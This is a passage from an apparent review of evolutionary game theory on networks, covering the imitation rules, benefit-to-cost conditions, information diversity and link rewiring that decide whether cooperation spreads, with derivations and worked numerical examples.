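One way to restore the argument is to have agents check that an action would raise their own payoff before they copy it, as rational imitators do in public goods games. *Relative Best Response Dynamics in Finite and Convex Network Games* (Govaert, Cenedese and colleagues, 2019) studies a wider family of such rules. An agent considers only its own action and those of its neighbours, or of its $h$ most successful neighbours, and chooses the one that would earn it the most. In any potential game with finitely many actions, agents who revise one at a time stop switching after a finite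 number of steps. This result holds on any network and allows payoffs to be local.

The state they reach is a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by switching to an action it is allowed to consider. This may be far from an ordinary Nash equilibrium. On the ring with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$, a defector at the end of a longer block would gain 0.2 by cooperating, so it switches. A lone defector would lose 0.6, so it stays. Cooperators next to a defector would also lose by switching. Cooperators with two cooperating neighbors would earn 2.6 instead of 2 by defecting, but they don't consider it because they have no defector to copy. Each initial block of defectors therefore shrinks to a single defector. If half of the agents cooperate at first, in random positions, about three quarters cooperate in the end.

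Like rational imitators, these agents need to know what an action would earn them. When agents lack that knowledge, a convergence proof has to use a specific feature of the game or the network. In the best-shot game, the number of contributors can only fall. On the ring, an agent and the neighbour it looks at have two other neighbours in total, so there are only four cases to compare for each pair of actions.

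On a square grid, the payoffs along a border depend on its shape, which changes whenever a player switches strategy. Cooper and colleagues left trees and grids as open problems in 2011. Simulations led them to suspect that regular lattices behave much like the complete graph, but they saw no way to extend their proof.

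## 2006–2026: the benefit-to-cost condition, and how information and changing links alter it

Since 2006, researchers have obtained general answers for agents who play and learn with the same neighbours by assuming that payoffs matter very little. They use the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost $c$ for each neighbour to give that neighbour a larger benefit $b$. A defector incurs no cost and provides no benefit. In the earlier notation, $R = b-c$, $S = -c$, $T = b$ and $P = 0$. The question is how large $b/c$ must be for cooperation to spread by copying.

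### The payoff gap across a link

Suppose everybody has $k$ neighbours, and consider a link between a cooperator and a defector. Let $q_{CC}$ be the chance that another neighbour of the cooperator cooperates, and $q_{CD}$ the chance that another neighbour of the defector does. The cooperator earns $b(k-1)q_{CC} - kc$ on average. The defector earns $b[1 + (k-1)q_{CD}]$, where the 1 stands for the gift it receives from this cooperator. The gap between them is

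$$\pi_C - \pi_D = b\,[(k-1)(q_{CC} - q_{CD}) - 1] - kc.$$

Cooperators can therefore come out ahead only if they have enough additional cooperating neighbours to make up for both the gift and the cost.

How many they have depends on how the actions are arranged on the network. Under weak selection, payoffs only slightly bias copying that is otherwise random, so random copying determines the arrangement. When a defector copies a cooperating neighbour, it creates one link between cooperators with that neighbour and, on average, $(k-1)q_{CD}$ more with its other neighbours. When a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour, it destroys $(k-1)q_{CC}$ such links. The two kinds of switch are equally frequent under random copying, so the number of links between cooperators stays steady when

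$$1 + (k-1)q_{CD} = (k-1)q_{CC}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q_{CC} - q_{CD} = \frac{1}{k-1}.$$

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives the benefit-to-cost condition with pair approximation, which estimates the make-up of larger neighbourhoods from the frequencies of linked pairs. The approximation is exact only on infinite networks without loops.

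So the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. The extra $b$ it receives offsets the $b$ it gives the defector, and the gap between their average payoffs shrinks to $-kc$. For instance, if each has four neighbours and half the population cooperates, the cooperator has on average two cooperators among its other three neighbours and the defector has one. If $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, they earn 6 and 10. If $b = 100$, they earn 196 and 200. An agent who compares itself with one neighbour therefore finds that defectors do better on average, however large the benefit is.

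In a finite population, the benefit even counts slightly against cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) gives the condition for cooperation to have the advantage under two related rules as $-(n-1)c - b > 0$, which no positive $b$ and $c$ can meet. The left-hand side is also a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's on the complete graph, where each has $n-1$ neighbours and the cooperator has one fewer cooperating neighbour. Under these rules, the network therefore does not affect whether cooperation has the advantage when selection is weak.

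### Comparing neighbours with each other

Ohtsuki and colleagues studied three other rules, in which an agent's fitness is a constant plus a small multiple of its payoff. The best known is death–birth updating. In its biological version, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) also describes the rule as social learning, in which an agent drops its action and copies a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to fitness.

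Under this rule, the agents whose payoffs matter are two neighbours of the revising agent. A cooperator and a defector in that position get the same from the revising agent, so the gift no longer separates them. The gap is

$$b(k-1)(q_{CC} - q_{CD}) - kc = b - kc,$$

and cooperators come out ahead if $b/c > k$.

If the agent also counts its own payoff, and may keep its action, the condition is $b/c > k+2$. The extra 2 comes from mixing the two kinds of comparison. Averaged over all revisions, there are $k$ comparisons between a cooperator and a defector who are both neighbours of the revising agent for every two between a revising agent and its own neighbour. Cooperation gains if

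$$k(b - kc) - 2kc > 0,$$

which is the same as $b/c > k+2$.

| How an action spreads, under weak selection | Whose payoffs compete | Cooperation has the advantage if |
|---|---|---|
| An agent compares itself with one random neighbour | the agent's and the neighbour's | never |
| An agent copies one of its neighbours, in proportion to fitness | two neighbours' | $b/c > k$ |
| The same, but the agent may also keep its own action | both of the above | $b/c > k+2$ |
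| A successful agent passes its action to a random neighbour | the agent's and the neighbour's | never |

Cooperators have "the advantage" when a single cooperator among $n-1$ defectors takes over with a probability above $1/n$, its chance under random copying. Even then, a lone cooperator usually dies out. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that, for the last rule in the table, no starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors helps cooperation.

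In Cournot market terms, an agent's neighbour is partly its competitor, while two neighbours of the same agent are more like strangers to each other.

For general payoffs, the death–birth condition becomes $(k+1)R + (k-1)S > (k-1)T + (k+1)P$. Solving it for $k$ gives the ratio that Rand, Nowak and colleagues, and later Grujić and Lenaerts, compared with the number of neighbours in their experiments. A person who looks at one neighbour at a time would not be expected to follow this condition. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) extends both conditions to communities with different degrees, replacing $k$ or $k+2$ with an average over the communities.

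Ohtsuki and colleagues checked their rule, $b/c > k$, in simulations of 100 and 500 agents, with a million runs for each setting. The condition was necessary but not quite sufficient, with the largest discrepancies on networks with unequal degrees and ten neighbours on average. For equal degrees, the exact threshold for $b/c$ is $k(n-2)/(n-2k)$, where $n$ is the number of agents. With ten neighbours each, that is 12.3 for 100 agents and 10.4 for 500.

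### Why proportional imitation can do better or worse

Weak selection requires agents to copy worse-off neighbours almost as often as better-off ones. Proportional imitators never copy worse-off neighbours, even when payoff differences are tiny, and scaling all payoffs down while keeping $\Phi$ fixed only slows the process. The result that cooperation always loses therefore applies to an agent who mostly copies at random and occasionally follows proportional imitation with a fixed $\Phi$, but not necessarily to one who always follows the rule.

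The formula for the gap remains useful for pure proportional imitation if all agents have $k$ neighbours and $\Phi$ is the same everywhere. Because net copying along a link is linear in the payoff difference, the expected change in the number of cooperators is then proportional to the sum of the gaps over all links between cooperators and defectors. The clustering differs, however, because the rule now influences it.

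On a ring, the cooperator and the defector at a border each have one other neighbour. The best case for the cooperator is that its other neighbour cooperates and the defector's other neighbour defects. Even then the gap is $-2c$, so cooperation loses for every $b$, which agrees with the proofs for the ring. On a lattice with eight neighbours per agent, a cooperator at a straight border has three more cooperators among its other neighbours than the defector opposite. The gap is $2b - 8c$, so the cooperator earns more if $b/c > 4$. But the border doesn't stay straight under proportional imitation, and in Hauert's simulations cooperators survived only if the cost of cooperating was low.

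Unequal degrees can widen the difference between results under strong and weak payoff effects. The cooperating hub in the earlier example has 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. When payoffs are summed, a defector linked only to this hub may copy it whenever $b/c$ exceeds about 2.2. But under weak selection with death–birth updating and payoffs from about one game per round, cooperation needs a higher $b/c$ on scale-free networks than on networks with equal degrees.

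### How much information an agent uses

*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* uses a rule with two parameters, $s$ and $\theta$, to cover the range between looking at one neighbour and looking at all of them. An agent sees $s$ of its $k$ neighbours, chosen at random. It gives its own fitness a weight $\theta$ and divides the remaining $1-\theta$ equally among those $s$ neighbours. It then keeps its own action or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to weight times fitness. The rule is a comparison with one neighbour when $s = 1$ and $\theta = 1/2$, and death–birth updating when $s = k$ and $\theta = 0$.

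In a large population where everyone has $k$ neighbours, the paper's condition for at least two role models simplifies to

$$\frac{b}{c} > k + \frac{2\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{s(k-1)}{s-1}.$$

The added term is the amount by which attention to oneself raises the threshold. If $\theta = 0$, it disappears, and seeing two neighbours is as good for cooperation as seeing all of them. Otherwise the term falls as $s$ rises, because a larger share of the comparisons are then between two neighbours. The table gives the thresholds when each agent has six neighbours, as in some of the paper's simulations of 100 agents.

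| Neighbours seen | Weight on own payoff | Threshold for $b/c$, large population | Threshold, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | none | none |
| 2 | 1/3 | 16 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 11 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |

Cooperation is harder when agents differ in how many neighbours they see, unless they ignore their own payoffs. This is because seeing two neighbours instead of three raises the benefit-to-cost threshold more than seeing four instead of three lowers it. With five neighbours each and equal weights, the large-population thresholds for seeing two, three and four of them are 13, 9 and 7.7.

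The paper reports an exception for public goods games in which every agent hosts a group. If few of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, contributors benefit when agents give more weight to their own payoffs and see fewer neighbours. According to the formulas, this requires $k^2 + k + 2 > 2n$, or at least 14 neighbours each among 100 agents, and the critical multiplier is then always above the group size. Contributing at such a multiplier raises an agent's own payoff anyway, so the exception never helps contributors in a real social dilemma. For example, with 15 neighbours and no links between them, the group size is 16, and the critical multiplier is 19.5 if agents ignore their own payoffs and 18.9 if they rely almost entirely on them. When half of the possible links between neighbours exist, the figures are 12.6 and 18.9, so ignoring one's own payoff helps contributors again.

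*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) gives each agent its own $s_i$ and $\theta_i$. On a network with equal degrees, cooperation does best when all agents see the same number of neighbours. On a scale-free network, it does better when hubs see more neighbours than other agents. Reversing that allocation raises the threshold and can make it negative, in which case selection favours paying a cost to harm one's neighbours.

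The strength of competition between two neighbours of agent $j$ contains the factor

$$\frac{k_j}{k_j-1}\cdot\frac{s_j-1}{s_j}.$$

This quantity is 0 when the agent sees one neighbour and 1 when it sees all of them. An agent with two neighbours reaches 1 by seeing both, but a hub with 20 neighbours gets only 0.53 from seeing two, 0.84 from five and 0.95 from ten. Because the gains shrink quickly, it makes sense to give hubs more of a fixed total of information than other agents, but not nearly all of it. Wang finds that such moderate differences work best when agents give their own payoffs a large weight, and that larger differences in favour of hubs help more when agents ignore their own payoffs.

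Cooperation on scale-free networks also benefits when hubs rely more on their own payoffs than other agents do, at least if the average weight on own payoffs is high. If the average is low, cooperation does slightly better when hubs rely less on their own payoffs. Wang reports that data from collaboration networks on the software platform GitHub support the predictions. In a version where information settings spread together with actions, cooperators gain a large advantage if they rely on their own payoffs more than defectors do. This is to be expected, because agents who rely more on their own payoffs switch less often, and an action whose users switch less often spreads even when payoffs have no effect.

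An agent must know some of its neighbours' payoffs to use any of these rules. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* drops proportional imitation and simulates only best response for agents who can't see those payoffs.

### Role models from different groups

When people meet in groups, two role models may be rivals in the same group. In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) study agents who each belong to $k$ groups of $m$ members and play a separate game in each group. A revising agent picks $s$ of its groups and $q$ other members from each. It then copies one of these $sq$ role models with probability proportional to fitness, ignoring its own payoff.

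Under weak selection, the rule affects cooperation only through what Lin and colleagues call information diversity. This is the probability that two of the role models come from different groups, which is

$$D = \frac{sq-q}{sq-1}.$$

In the linear public goods game, contributors have the advantage if the multiplier exceeds

$$r^* = \frac{m(k-1)}{k} + \frac{m}{k\eta}, \qquad \eta = 1 + \frac{k(m-1)}{(1/D - 1)(k-1)(m-1) + 1},$$

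with $\eta = 1$ when $D = 0$. Suppose that everyone belongs to four groups of five.

| Role models | Information diversity | Critical multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more from one group | 0 | 5.00 |
| All four other members of two groups | 0.57 | 4.23 |
| All four other members of all four groups | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| One member from each of two groups | 1 | 3.82 |

Consulting two people from different groups thus supports cooperation more than consulting all 16 people an agent plays with. If all role models come from one group, the critical multiplier equals the group size, at which contributors get back what they put in, so the network doesn't help. Within a group, free riders always earn more than contributors, while role models from different groups differ more in what their groups have produced.

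Lin and colleagues prove that more diverse information makes the condition for cooperation easier to meet in every social dilemma of this kind, including those where contributions have threshold effects. They find the same in simulations with groups of unequal size. The possible gain is limited because the critical multiplier can't fall below $m(k-1)/k$, which approaches the group size as agents join more groups. With groups of two, the game becomes the donation game and the condition is again $b/c > k$.

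In *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), agents can also judge whole groups. An agent chooses one of its groups and then copies a member of it, possibly itself. Success can influence the choice of group, the choice of member or both. A group's success is its members' average payoff. Agents occasionally choose an action at random, so no action disappears for good. Cooperation has the advantage if its long-run share exceeds one half.

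Cooperation does best if agents choose a group by its success and then a role model within it at random. More cooperative groups earn more per member from their own pools, so agents are more likely to choose them. Choosing at random within the group removes the free riders' advantage over their fellow members. Across five networks of political collaboration, the average critical multiplier, divided by the average group size, was 0.10 under this rule. It was 0.85 when success influenced both choices and 1.21 when it influenced only the choice of role model. The last figure is consistent with Lin and colleagues' result for role models from a single group.

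In 12,082 populations of six to eight agents, choosing the group but not the member by success brought the critical multiplier below the average group size in 99.7% of cases, compared with 0.02% for choosing only the member by success.

Wang and colleagues then let the rules spread too, by having agents copy both the action and the rule of their role model. They report that cooperation and group-based copying reinforce each other. The effect was modest in a network of historians who publish together, where cooperators who chose groups by success made up 15.1% of the population, and cooperators with the other two rules made up 12.8% and 12.7%. About 37% of cooperators therefore used the group-based rule, compared with a third if rules made no difference. Cooperators were still a minority, at about 41% of the population.

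### When neighbours' success counts as one's own

In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent's fitness depends on its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the average payoff of its neighbours. Higher neighbour payoffs raise an agent's fitness if $\lambda$ is positive and lower it if $\lambda$ is negative. Agents follow death–birth updating, so $\lambda$ affects how likely an agent's neighbours are to copy it.

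A short calculation gives the condition on a large network where everyone has $k$ neighbours and few of them are linked to each other. Between a cooperator and a defector who are both neighbours of the revising agent, the gap in their own payoffs per game is $b/k - c$. The gap in their neighbours' average payoffs is $(b-c)/k$, which favours the cooperator because its neighbours benefit from what it gives. For $\lambda > -1$, cooperation therefore has the advantage if

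$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{k+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 4 to 3 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and rises to 7 at $\lambda = -0.5$. The threshold grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches $-1$. Xiong and colleagues find the same kind of curve on random, small-world and scale-free networks, but the sudden jump occurs at a different $\lambda$ on each. Beyond the jump, the condition reverses, so larger benefits hinder cooperation.

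A single agent with a non-zero $\lambda$ can shift the threshold for the whole population, but the tendency must be much stronger than when every agent shares it. On scale-free networks, the size of the shift is roughly proportional to that agent's number of neighbours, so hubs have the largest effect. If agents differ in $\lambda$, the outcome depends on how the values are distributed as well as on their average.

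### Links that change

Agents who can drop defectors and find cooperators change the clustering directly. From the formula for the link gap, a cooperator earns more than the defector next to it if

$$(k-1)(q_{CC} - q_{CD}) > 1 + \frac{kc}{b}.$$

With $k = 4$, $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the cooperator needs 1.8 more cooperators among its other three neighbours than the defector has among its own other three to match the defector's payoff. Random copying on a fixed network provides one more. Rewiring could provide up to three more, and with three the cooperator would earn 6 more than the defector.

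*Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto, 2022) studies an extreme form of rewiring. At each step, one of two randomly chosen agents decides whether they are linked. It creates or keeps the link if the other cooperates and cuts it if the other defects. If actions stay fixed, the cooperators end up as a core in which every pair is linked, while no two defectors are linked. A cooperator and a defector are linked half the time, because the defector creates the link when it decides and the cooperator cuts it.

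This core does not guarantee that cooperators earn more. In a large population where a share $x$ cooperates, a cooperator's payoff is proportional to $(b-c)x - c(1-x)/2$ and a defector's to $bx/2$. Cooperators therefore earn more if

$$x > \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

If links adjust much faster than actions and $b > 2c$, rewiring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which either action can take over if enough of the population starts with it. Cooperation takes over if cooperators start as more than half the population when $b = 3c$, or more than a quarter when $b = 5c$. When $b = 2c$ the threshold is 100%, so defectors earn more in every mixed population.

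Bara and colleagues set $b = 100$ and $c = 50$ in their simulations, to match an experiment, and started with 15 cooperators among 20 agents. Once the links have settled, a cooperator in this population earns 575 on average and a defector 750. When agents copied anyone who earned more, nearly everyone ended up defecting unless links changed at least ten times as fast as actions. At those ratios some cooperation remained, but only because the simulations stopped before everyone had time to switch. Bara and colleagues expect the threshold to disappear in long enough runs.

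That caution also applies to experiments with people, which typically last for tens of rounds. In several of them, cooperation was higher when 30% of pairs could update their link in each round than when 10% or none could. Letting people change links may sustain cooperation, or it may only slow its decline.

The starting network can also change the result. When all 15 cooperators began as a fully linked group and the defectors had no links, cooperation did well if actions changed either quickly or very slowly compared with links, and badly in between. A defector that has just linked to one cooperator earns 100, while a cooperator in the group earns about 650, so a defector that compares payoffs soon copies cooperation. Once each defector has more than six links, defectors earn more than cooperators, and cooperators copy defection.

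Bara and colleagues also tested agents who ignore payoffs and follow the majority. If a fifth of its neighbours defecting was enough to make a cooperator switch, the results were similar to those for payoff-based copying. If it took a majority, cooperation only grew. Under the Fermi rule cooperation did well at all speeds, but this result is doubtful. Their formula for the payoff difference also subtracts $c$ per neighbour from defectors' payoffs, which removes the advantage of defecting. If the simulations used it, the agents were not playing a prisoner's dilemma.

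Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, use the correct payoffs and let links adjust instantly. Each agent has a level of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1, and the link between two agents has a strength equal to the average of their levels. Agents gradually move towards their neighbours' levels, faster when the link is stronger and when the neighbour earns more, according to the Fermi rule.

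Without noise, Russell and colleagues prove that a large population always converges to a single level of cooperation. When a share $w$ starts at full cooperation and the rest at none, the average level never falls if $b \geq 3c$ and $w$ lies between $c/(b-c)$ and $1 - c/(b-c)$. The lower limit is the tipping point described above. The upper limit is unnecessary, because the more cooperative group still earns more throughout when $w$ exceeds it. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, cooperators therefore need to make up at least a third of the population at the start. The final level then approaches full cooperation as the choice intensity $\beta$ grows.

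Some of the increase in cooperation does not depend on payoffs. If $\beta = 0$, the final level of cooperation is $\sqrt{w(1+w)/2}$, or 0.61 when half of the agents start as cooperators. This happens because agents have stronger links to cooperators and so move towards them more. On a complete network with fixed, equal links, the level would stay at one half.

The condition $b \geq 3c$ has a simple explanation. Suppose everybody cooperates at level $L$ and one agent raises its own level by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each of its links becomes stronger by $\varepsilon/2$, which is worth $(b-c)L\varepsilon/2$, and its additional contributions cost $cL\varepsilon$. The agent's payoff per neighbour changes by

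$$\frac{(b-3c)L\varepsilon}{2}.$$

When links respond this quickly and $b > 3c$, an agent raises its own payoff by cooperating more, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium and consensus at a level between 0 and 1 is not. Without noise, imitators still stay at such a consensus.

Small random changes in the agents' levels can free them. In a simulation of 11 agents with $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the population first gathered near one level and then drifted towards full cooperation. On the complete network, the same noise led it towards defection. Russell and colleagues prove that a steady distribution of levels exists if the variance of the noise per unit of time exceeds 4, which is very large for levels between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover their own large-population example of noise helping cooperation, which uses a variance of 0.01 and rests on numerical calculation alone.
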